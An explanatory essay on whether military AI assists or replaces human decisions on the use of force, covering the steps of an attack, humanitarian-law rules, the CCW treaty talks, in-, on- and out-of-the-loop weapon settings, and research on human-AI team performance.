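# Military AI that assists human decisions instead of replacing them, and whether a treaty could enforce it

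## The problem, the people involved and the law that already applies

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort information, plan operations and, increasingly, direct weapons. AI can either augment or replace human decisions on the use of force. Under augmentation, people still make these decisions, and AI informs them or carries them out. Under replacement, the AI system makes a decision that a person used to make. Since 2014, governments have been discussing at United Nations meetings in Geneva whether they need new law to keep people in charge of these decisions.

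A decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action to people but does not release weapons itself. The Maven Smart System, which the US military is adopting, is one example. It connects operators with sensor feeds, weapons and algorithms, and an executive at Palantir, the company that built it, has called it "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and use force against targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a JURIST article by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, describes Maven and gives Bullfrog as an example of autonomy already in hardware. Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, detects and tracks drones and aims firearms at them automatically. Whether it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system depends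 on who or what fires the shot.

Estimates of how far such weapons have spread depend on similarly fine distinctions. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say the weapons have been used in select instances in conflict zones but not rolled out widely. Blanchard writes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons cause casualties daily in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both can be right only if they define "autonomous" differently.

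Weapons that need no operator have several military advantages. An enemy can jam the link between a remotely piloted drone and its pilot, but a weapon that needs no operator can keep working without a link, as Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out. It may also act faster and stay out longer, it helps an army that is short of frontline soldiers, and if it is cheap, losing it hardly matters. Most of these advantages come from doing without the person, so keeping a person in charge means giving up some military advantage. Blanchard weighs the advantages against the danger to civilians, because battlefields are complicated and the technology by itself is unlikely to be able to tell a civilian from a soldier.

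### The steps of an attack

An attack is a sequence of tasks. Armed forces use various names for these tasks, but six steps cover them: find, identify, track, select, engage and assess.

A hypothetical battery illustrates the steps. It has 12 loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle until they find a target and then destroy themselves in striking it. One commander and two operators run the battery, and its software proposes 40 targets an hour. These figures are invented.

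Forty candidates an hour is one every 90 seconds. If the two operators split them and do nothing else, each has three minutes per candidate. Each munition can strike only once, so the battery can attack at most 12 of the first hour's 40 candidates. A person or software must reject or postpone the other 28. At every step, the battery's AI could either help the crew or do the work in their place.

| Step | The task | AI assists | AI takes over |
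|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice that something is there | Software highlights movement on a video feed that an operator is watching | Software scans all the feeds and shows people only its own detections |
| Identify | Work out what it is | Software suggests "rocket launcher" and an operator checks the image | The software's label goes forward unchecked |
| Track | Keep hold of the same object as it moves | Software keeps a marker on the vehicle while an operator follows it | Software loses the vehicle and finds it again with nobody watching |
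| Select | Choose what to attack, and with which munition | Software ranks the candidates and the commander chooses | Software assigns a munition to a candidate |
| Engage | Use force | The munition steers itself to the vehicle that the commander chose | The munition attacks whatever matches its stored criteria |
| Assess | Establish what the strike did | Software lines up images from before and after | Software records the target as destroyed, or orders a second strike |

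A commander can hand a step to software without handing over a decision on the use of force. If the commander has ordered the destruction of a particular launcher and software tracks it across a town, the decision is still the commander's. Software most clearly replaces human decisions when it selects and engages targets. Identification is harder to classify. Suppose the commander approves a strike on "a rocket launcher" based only on the software's label. The commander has decided to hit a rocket launcher but has left it to the software to determine whether this object is one.

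Mistakes at one step also carry over into later ones. If a tracker loses the launcher behind a warehouse and picks up a milk lorry on the other side, a properly approved strike will hit the wrong vehicle. If the software failed to show the family in the next yard, the operators won't find them in any later check unless somebody looks at the raw video. This is a reason to ask for human input at named steps and not just somewhere in the process. Winter reports that Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, ask this of designers.

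Diplomats argue about the same steps because the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that perform all three steps of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. They warn that if identification is left out, the talks could end up regulating guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so a separate requirement might exclude some weapons. Bruun and colleagues think these positions reflect which weapons each state wants to keep inside or outside any future rules.

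### Three rules, and whom they bind

Even without a new treaty, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever technology is involved. Three of its rules matter most here. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the treaty wording quoted by the Israeli human rights organisation HaMoked. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

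All three are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. They are also customary law, according to *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that acts as guardian of this body of law. Customary status matters because some major military powers, including the United States, never ratified the protocol.

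A program that recognises vehicles very accurately would still be a long way from applying these rules. Under the rule of distinction, an object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law. A bridge can meet that test while an army is using it and fail it once the army has moved on, even though the bridge looks the same. Winter cites a Palestinian submission to the Geneva talks which warned that a system might make the cruder error of treating every man of military age as a combatant.

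Proportionality requires comparing two unlike things, civilian harm and military advantage, and the size of the advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that day. The duty to take precautions continues after the commander approves a strike. For example, a bus may pull up beside the targeted launcher while the munition circles for ten minutes after approval. The attacker must call off the strike if the harm would now be excessive.

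People and states carry these duties. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* states explicitly that the duty to comply with the law falls on the humans who use a weapon, not on the weapon itself. Those who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement (ICRC, 2026). Governments have accepted much of this. In 2019 they agreed that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". A 2022 report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, confirmed that a state answers for its internationally wrongful acts involving an autonomous weapon, as it does for any others. If one of the battery's munitions hits an ambulance, then, the legal questions are for the operators, the commander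 and their government, not for the software.

That settles who answers for an attack, but not how much that person must have known or been able to do. The drafts in Geneva call for "human judgement and control" that suits the context, while campaigners and the ICRC prefer "meaningful human control". The difference in wording reflects a legal disagreement. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think IHL already implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply, not as existing obligations. The legal scholar Tim McFarland, whom Winter quotes, finds no rule of IHL that necessarily rules out some reliance on machines. If the ICRC's side is right, a treaty clause on human control would spell out a duty that every army already has. On the American view, the clause would create a new duty, and a government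 may reasonably want to know what burdens it would impose before agreeing.

Existing law prohibits any weapon that its users cannot reliably direct at a military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC thinks this prohibition could cover systems whose behaviour changes through machine learning after activation, because users can no longer predict what those systems will do. It would not cover a battery whose software stays fixed and whose crew understands it, but the crew would still have to apply the three rules to each strike.

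### The CCW and the single objector

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its prohibitions are in five attached protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains that any party may propose another protocol, and a binding rule on autonomous weapons would most naturally become the sixth. The 1995 laser protocol is the hopeful precedent, since states agreed on that ban before anyone had used the weapon.

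UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine, but not Iran, North Korea or Syria. According to the ICRC, a state joins by accepting at least two of the five protocols and may decline the rest. The list shows 121 states in the protocol on undetectable fragments but only 99 in the one on explosive remnants of war. So even if every party agreed on the text of a sixth protocol, it would bind only the states that accepted it.

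A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017, does the drafting. It is open to all parties to the treaty, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups can attend. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, press for binding rules, but the parties make the decisions.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal, however many states support it. This requirement was never clearly written down. The rule on decisions in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) does not mention consensus and refers instead to Article 8 of the convention, which requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as they adopted the convention itself. According to Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, they adopted it without a vote only because the delegates of 1980 could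 not agree on how to vote. The practice continued, and the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records the president's statement at the 2001 Review Conference that the parties had never taken a decision by vote.

Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, argues that the parties could therefore switch to a two-thirds majority, and cites a 1995 opinion from the UN's lawyers that they are free to choose another procedure. The legal argument looks sound, but a state that relies on its veto has good reason to resist the switch. The other parties would then have to outvote it, which they have never done to any state in this forum. Rosert also gives the argument for consensus, that states are more likely to comply with rules they have agreed to.

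A state that opposes a treaty can obstruct the talks as well as refuse the finished text. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), an account from a disarmament campaign, reports that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless observers were restricted, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally. In November 2026, most governments wanted treaty negotiations but the United States and Russia did not, and the result was two more years of drafting with the legal form left open, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

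A state that objects in the CCW cannot stop other states from making a treaty elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines made one in 1997, and supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did so in 2008, each time after states in the CCW had failed to agree. But the states that objected in the CCW can stay out of the new treaty.

### Design and outside knowledge

Whether a treaty could keep people in charge of force depends on two separate questions. The first is whether a weapon can be designed so that people really decide. The second is whether other states could find out, and do anything about it, if a government fielded a weapon that didn't meet that standard.

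Suppose the battery's government declares that the commander approves every strike, an arrangement usually called having a human "in the loop". Even so, with a new candidate target every 90 seconds, the commander might weigh each one or might press the button out of habit. Which happens depends on the time available, what the screen shows and how the crew has trained, all of which engineers and officers can work on.

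Suppose the commander's approval is a real decision every time. A neighbouring state still sees 12 munitions and three soldiers. If a software setting allows the munitions to attack without approval, switching it on changes neither number. The government may be honest but unable to prove it. If it let inspectors in, they could confirm that the approval button exists without learning whether anyone had ever refused an attack.

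## Telling whether a human is in the loop, on the loop or out of it

The battery's government declared that the commander approves every strike. That would put a human in the loop, because the system cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a person who is watching stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an individual attack once the system is active. These terms describe ways of using a weapon, although people often apply them to models of weapon. A crew can sometimes move a weapon from one category to another by changing a setting.

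### Four questions about one engagement

These questions concern a single engagement, meaning one use of force against one target or group of targets. Asking them about a weapon in general easily leads to mistakes.

1. Which steps of the attack does software carry out?
2. If the person does nothing, does the attack go ahead?
3. If it does, can the person still stop it in time?
4. What does the person know about this particular target?

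A crew can be out of the loop for tracking targets but in the loop for engaging them. Because the loop terms concern the use of force, selecting and engaging targets are the steps that matter most.

The main test is what the munitions do if the human does nothing. Suppose the commander faints. If the munitions keep circling, the commander was in the loop. If they attack anyway, the commander was on the loop if someone could have stopped them, and out of it if no one could.

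To stop an attack, a person needs a warning, a working data link, a weapon that can still break off, and enough time to act. The override window is the time between a system's warning that it will attack and the last moment a person can stop it. If that window lasts two seconds, hardly anyone could look at the picture, understand it and press a button. That person is in practice out of the loop, even if they are on the loop according to the manual.

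Whether a person has approved a particular attack depends on what they know about the target. A commander who approves strikes on "launchers", rather than on the launcher behind the warehouse, has approved a type of attack and left the software to choose the individual targets.

### One battery, three settings

Suppose the hypothetical battery's software has three settings, labelled Approve, Veto and Free. Under Approve, a munition circles until the commander confirms a strike on a particular candidate target. Under Veto, the software assigns a munition to a target and warns the operators, who have 15 seconds to cancel. Under Free, the commander draws a box on the map and enters "rocket launchers" and a two-hour limit. The munitions then attack whatever matches, with their data links off.

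| Setting | If the crew does nothing | Can the crew stop a strike? | What the crew knows about the target | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | No attack | Yes, by withholding approval | Whatever the screen shows before approval | In the loop |
| Veto | Attack after 15 seconds | Yes, within the 15 seconds | Whatever someone can take in during that time | On the loop |
| Free | Attack | No | Only the type, the area and the period | Out of the loop |

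Suppose all three soldiers leave for 20 minutes. The software proposes a target every 90 seconds, so 13 candidates arrive while they are away. Under Approve, the crew returns to find 12 munitions still circling and a queue of candidates. Under Veto, the crew finds no munitions left if the software attacks every candidate. Under Free, the munitions may also be gone, but they would have been used even if the crew had stayed.

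The hardware is the same in every case. Real weapons can also work this way. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that a crew can run with a human either in or on the loop.

### Where the terms come from

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty reviewed artificial intelligence for NASA and divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studying how people supervise underwater robots, drew up a scale of ten levels. It runs from the person doing everything to the computer deciding everything, including whether to tell the person. Two neighbouring levels in the middle match today's distinction between in and on the loop. At the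 first, the computer acts if the person approves, and at the next, it acts after telling the person in time to stop it.

A 2012 Human Rights Watch report, which DiNapoli quotes, applied the idea of the loop to weapons. In-the-loop robots "can select targets and deliver force only with a human command". A human operator oversees on-the-loop robots and can override them. Out-of-the-loop robots act "without any human input or interaction". Read strictly, that phrase would exclude any weapon that a person had switched on, so definitions that start from the moment of activation work better.

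The roboticist Noel Sharkey later proposed a shorter, five-level ladder for weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* uses a slightly modified version, which splits "in the loop" into three levels. A person may select the target unaided, choose among targets suggested by software, or approve or reject a single target selected by software. The battery's commander has more to think about when choosing among five launchers on the screen than when approving or rejecting one.

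The US military sets out its own categories in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one that lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is designed to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The three vocabularies correspond roughly as follows.

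| Level on Sharkey's ladder | Who does what | Loop term | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In | Semi-autonomous |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses one | In | Semi-autonomous |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | In | Semi-autonomous |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | On | Operator-supervised autonomous |
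| 5 | Software selects and attacks within a mission set at activation | Out | Autonomous |

The Pentagon mainly classifies weapons by whether a person must approve the targets or can only veto them. A weapon that a person merely supervises counts as autonomous. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may still find, identify and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to engage.

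The definitions also use different tests, one based on what a weapon can do and the other on what its designers intend. If the battery's software could run Free but its makers meant crews to use only Approve, the battery would fit both definitions. If the makers do intend an autonomous mode, the department treats the whole system as autonomous even if crews only ever use Approve, so senior officials must generally review it.

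Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the newer text drops the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, because the Department of Defense defines an operator as a person. Larger changes may follow, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A later text may therefore have replaced the 2023 definitions.

### Hard cases

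The strikes under Free are out of the loop, though the commander might argue that drawing the box was an approval. What Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach supports the commander, since it places human control at the planning stage. They think it can work when planners know of an objective in advance and can map it with reasonable certainty, as they could a bridge. They reject it for targets of opportunity, because a state that owes civilians a duty of care then has nobody who can still influence the attack. Loitering munitions make this worse, since the situation may change while they search. The Pentagon's definitions also support classing these strikes as out of the loop. A commander may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a group, but a type, such as one model of tank, is too general.

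Tan describes a case that falls between these. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the description "tanks from that formation" may now fit any tank over a wide area. If software has to work out which tanks used to belong to the formation, it is selecting targets. Tan thinks that letting the drones hunt the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and wants the Pentagon to clarify the rule.

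A homing missile has a human in the loop because somebody chose its target, and without that choice there would have been no attack. This is true even though the missile seems to fail the question about stopping, since nobody can call it back after launch. The Department of Defense classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on only after launch. The condition is that crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. If a crew fires the same missile down a road in the hope that vehicles will be there, the missile selects its own target. A definition based on who chose the target can leave out ordinary guided missiles, as India, Japan and Singapore want.

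Defensive guns are harder to classify because they must fire so quickly. The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM) detects and tracks incoming rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre shells at them. DiNapoli describes an operator who certifies the target within a small window, but also says the system can operate without human input. If the gun cannot fire until the operator presses a button, the operator is in the loop, however rushed. If it fires by itself, the operator is on the loop at best. Suppose the radar picks up a mortar round ten seconds before it lands and the gun must fire within four. Nobody can check much in four seconds, and Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that supervision this limited effectively leaves people out of the loop.

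Even so, some supporters of strict human control tolerate such guns. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a mere veto for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down rockets and shells. A person has less to judge in these cases because a mortar round cannot surrender or turn out to be a civilian. The Department of Defense's earlier text allowed supervised autonomous weapons for local defence but not for selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version refers to "materiel targets" instead, though neither wording obviously rules out attacking an aircraft with a crew inside.

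The last case is a decision-support system whose proposals a person approves by routine. The system does not release weapons itself, so nothing happens if everyone leaves the room. Directive 3000.09 does not cover it, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. Suppose the battery's commander has approved the last 200 proposals in about three seconds each, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The commander is still in the loop, but in practice the software is choosing the targets.

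In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover this kind of software. They say lethal decisions increasingly happen in the programs that combine sensor feeds and assign targets, rather than in the drone. The incentive to automate these programs further is strong. They write that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with one small drone.

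Bondar and Mande propose two tests for which systems the directive would cover. Their formal definition covers any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would exclude software that must wait for approval but include software whose approval step can be switched off. They also write that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include almost all decision support, even programs that only sort images. The formal definition is the better boundary because it marks the point at which an attack can happen if people do nothing, though neither test would identify a commander who approves everything. The formal definition also works for what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI plans and carries out several steps in a row. Tan finds it unclear where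 this would fall under current policy, but one can still ask whether any of those steps releases a weapon without a person's approval.

### A position in a process

That commander's example is the best argument against using the concept of the loop at all. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the concept and adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard for targeting.

Part of the complaint is that nobody can say where the loop is. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, shows the difficulty. A driver who steers and sets the speed is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping the distance. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that would accompany a fighter whose pilot "calls plays", and there are several ways to classify that pilot. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former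 NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. By contrast, *The Centaur's Dilemma* by James Baker counts every machine as having some person in its loop, since people wrote its code and decided to deploy it.

A more damaging complaint is that being "in the loop" describes a person's position in a process and sets no standard for the person's judgement. The British campaign group Article 36 imagined an operator who is in the loop but simply presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom DiNapoli cites, list nine roles that people play in automated decisions, from correcting the system's errors to being a "warm body" who is there to preserve a job. The term does not distinguish between these roles.

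Focusing on the loop can also hide mistakes that designers made years earlier. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy investigated and blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli adds that the idea of a loop is backwards, because people who use it start from the machine and ask where to put the human.

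Anyone with access to a system can test what it does when its operator does nothing, and the result does not depend on where one draws the loop. If the driver does nothing, the car brakes by itself. Engineers can run a trial with an idle operator to see whether an uncrewed aircraft will fire at something the pilot never chose if the pilot says nothing after the first order. If a commander in the loop falls asleep, the weapon will not fire, but if the commander is only on the loop, it can fire with nobody awake to stop it.

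The proposed replacement, meaningful human control, is much harder to test. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who favour it, wrote in 2019 that the requirement was "little more than an empty box" until someone specified its content. The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also hard to test. Tan reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Either phrase would improve on the crude distinction the loop draws, but people can check whether a human is in the loop, and nobody has yet defined either phrase precisely.

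DiNapoli is still right that the label doesn't measure the quality of human control. An idle-operator trial would not expose a confusing steering screen or a commander who approves everything in three seconds. To find those problems, someone has to examine what the person knew and had time to consider.

### Which settings count as augmentation

Approve counts as augmentation as long as the commander really decides. Two hundred approvals at three seconds each would be replacement, even though a human is in the loop. Free is replacement because the software picks the targets. Sending a munition to destroy one particular bridge would not be replacement, because the commander would have chosen the target.

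People dispute the veto setting. Its defenders can argue that an attentive operator who lets a strike go ahead has decided to allow it. Armed forces also want the speed it offers. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who told US senators in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to make decisions "at the speed of relevance". In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that it was still possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

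An operator's silence looks the same whether they agreed, hesitated or were watching another screen. Under Approve, each of the battery's two operators has three minutes per candidate target, while under Veto they have 15 seconds from the warning. If a burst of candidates overwhelms them, the crew misses targets under Approve, but under Veto the munitions strike targets that nobody has checked.

By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to select the target or choose among several candidates. They would allow a simple yes or no in some cases, such as when planners have already picked the target, and a veto for purely defensive systems. Because the battery's munitions loiter, even Approve might fall short of their default if the screen offered only one candidate at a time. A veto is closer to augmentation when the operator has plenty of time to use it and there are few targets.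 It is closer to replacement when the battery hunts vehicles in a town and the operator has 15 seconds per strike.

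## Deciding whether a task should be assisted or handed over

A crew that uses Approve works more slowly than one that uses Veto or Free, handles fewer targets and depends on a working data link. People who favour augmentation think this is worth it for five reasons. They argue that applying the law takes judgement about circumstances, that somebody should be responsible for each attack, and that killing people by algorithm offends their dignity. They also argue that a person can stop an accident from becoming a war, and that people and software are good at different things. These reasons don't all apply to the same weapons. The dignity argument, for example, doesn't apply to shooting down an empty drone. Better software could also weaken the argument from legal judgement, but not the one from dignity.

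### Legal judgement and the duty to verify

Some targets, such as warships, are military objectives by nature and will still be lawful targets in an hour. Others are lawful only for a time, such as a bridge while an army is using it or a civilian bus while it carries troops. An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a stored description of a target, such as a shape or a heat pattern. The ICRC doubts that any such description can capture the cues that show whether a bus is a lawful target, let alone whether a person is surrendering. It concludes that whoever activates the weapon must judge in advance that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it is active.

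To use Free, the battery's commander would have to be confident that for two hours the software will not mistake anything else in the box for a rocket launcher, and that no family will stop beside a real one. That confidence may be reasonable in an empty desert, but not in a town.

Schmitt and Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that removing the human operator from a weapon is not in itself unlawful, because users can still aim it at military objectives and limit its effects, as the law requires. In their view, whether its use is lawful then depends on where and how an army uses it. They also suggested a way to handle proportionality. A commander could decide beforehand how much civilian harm each type of target would justify, for example one civilian death for a tank during intense fighting. Where that was too much, the commander would not use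 the weapon, or would change the figure remotely.

Changing the figure in flight requires a data link, which autonomous weapons are supposed to be able to operate without. Schmitt and Thurnher also accepted that software was unlikely to assess military advantage well any time soon, so people would still make the proportionality decision, but earlier. They and the ICRC therefore agree that people must judge proportionality, but disagree about how far ahead of a strike, and in how general terms, people can do so.

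Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, takes up this question through one rule. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or orders an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides this duty into four parts:

- gathering information about the possible target;
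- assessing how reliable that information is;
- deciding whether such a target is legally a military objective;
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other steps were about.

The Israeli loitering munition Harpy, for example, shares these parts with its crew. Before launch, the crew decides which radars are military objectives and how closely a signal must match one in the weapon's stored library. Harpy then circles over an area, compares any radar signals it picks up with the library and dives onto a match. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy breaks off. Its share is fairly modest because the signal it looks for is what marks the object as a hostile radar.

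Sari contrasts this with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets in images. Normally a crew assigns it a particular target. In Sari's example, it instead searches an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery, ranks what it finds and chooses a target. It has to rely on learned visual features that are only correlated with being an artillery piece, and it must keep tracking the same vehicle until it strikes. The software can go wrong in more ways, and the crew's advance decision to target "artillery" determines less of what the weapon will hit.

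In both cases, the duty concerns a particular object, and at activation there isn't one yet, so nobody can finish verifying at that point. Sari uses this to argue against the ICRC's claim that legal assessments can never pass to a machine. If only people may make these assessments, and the last of them must wait until the weapon has found something, then every autonomous weapon is illegal, which the ICRC does not believe. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should give up the claim, and finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves legal assessments for people.

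The ICRC could answer that a commander who has ruled out every unlawful match has done all the verification that matters. That seems right for an empty stretch of sea with only enemy missiles in the air, but it is much less convincing for vehicles on a road. On Sari's own reading, "everything feasible" includes having people check a target if they can feasibly do so and are more reliable than the machine, other things being equal. Sari would excuse an army from this only if the machine verifies well enough and the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the protection the check would provide. The battery's operators have three minutes per candidate and a working link, so their government could hardly claim that checking was not feasible.

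Proportionality raises the same problem of timing, because nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders before knowing which target the weapon will hit and who is near it. Sari describes three options. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a person, which is slow. It can make the assessment itself, which Sari says current AI cannot do. It can also abort the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which makes it far less useful. An army that wants to use Free lawfully in a populated area would have to choose one of these, and the first is close to Approve.

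### Soldiers as the standard of comparison

The argument from legal judgement assumes that people judge well. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, think critics of autonomous weapons rarely test this assumption. They cite research that attributes nearly half of the civilian casualties in the Afghanistan war to misidentification by people. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make soldiers worse at recognising what they see, and people holding a gun are more likely to think others are holding one.

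In one of their cases, women and girls in Afghanistan were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where American troops had come under attack. They had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers assumed they were men, and also mistook the sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one of the group and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen. A machine would not have been frightened or tired, and it would have expected an enemy because of earlier attacks only if somebody had built that expectation into it.

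Trabucco and Heller, legal researchers in Copenhagen, think machines will eventually do better than people in some situations, though they don't claim that machines already do. They want researchers to compare the two task by task. As a sign of progress, they mention a security scanner for doorways that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 percent accuracy. But suppose a detector used in a village is right 95 percent of the time about whether somebody is armed, and 10 of the 1,000 people it sees are. It will flag nine or ten armed people and about 50 unarmed ones. A weapon that relied on this detector could therefore kill mostly civilians despite its high accuracy. This doesn't show that people are better, because a soldier who is right less often would do worse still.

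Their comparison also leaves out a third possibility, in which the machine advises a person who makes the decision. A sensor that can tell a sickle from a rifle could have warned the soldiers in Afghanistan before they fired. A person advised by the machine would gain most of its advantages in the comparison, including sharper vision, endurance and the ability to combine many sources. Whether people use such advice well is a question for experiments.

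### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on tasks such as classifying images or spotting fake reviews. To make different tasks comparable, the paper reports differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

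The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Two tasks from one study, run with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
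| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the software, while people who are bad at it overrule the software when it is right.

Most of those experiments predate today's AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, a 2026 update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. The update covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and the pattern is the same. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the job, but the studies also differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause.

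These findings are a concern for the battery because Approve works like more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, in which a person made the final decision after receiving the software's input. If the software recognises vehicles better than the operators do, asking them to confirm its labels could lower the share of correct decisions.

Accuracy is a poor measure of an attack, however, because it counts every error the same. Take 100 vehicles that the software calls launchers, of which 90 really are. If the munitions attack them all, the software is right 90 times and ten strikes hit something else. Now add an operator who catches six of the ten mistakes but also wrongly rejects nine real launchers. The team makes 87 correct decisions instead of 90, so it would count as worse than the AI alone. But it makes four wrongful strikes instead of ten. Whether that is worth nine missed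 launchers depends on what the launchers are about to do and who is in the other vehicles. (These numbers are invented.)

How people receive the advice also matters. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average when they worked with an AI model. They gained even from a model that scored below the typical person, and even on questions the AI could not answer alone. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, teams gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. A screen that shows a target and two buttons gives advice of this second kind. An operator who could ask for another camera angle, or for the reasons behind a label, would be more like the people who improved.

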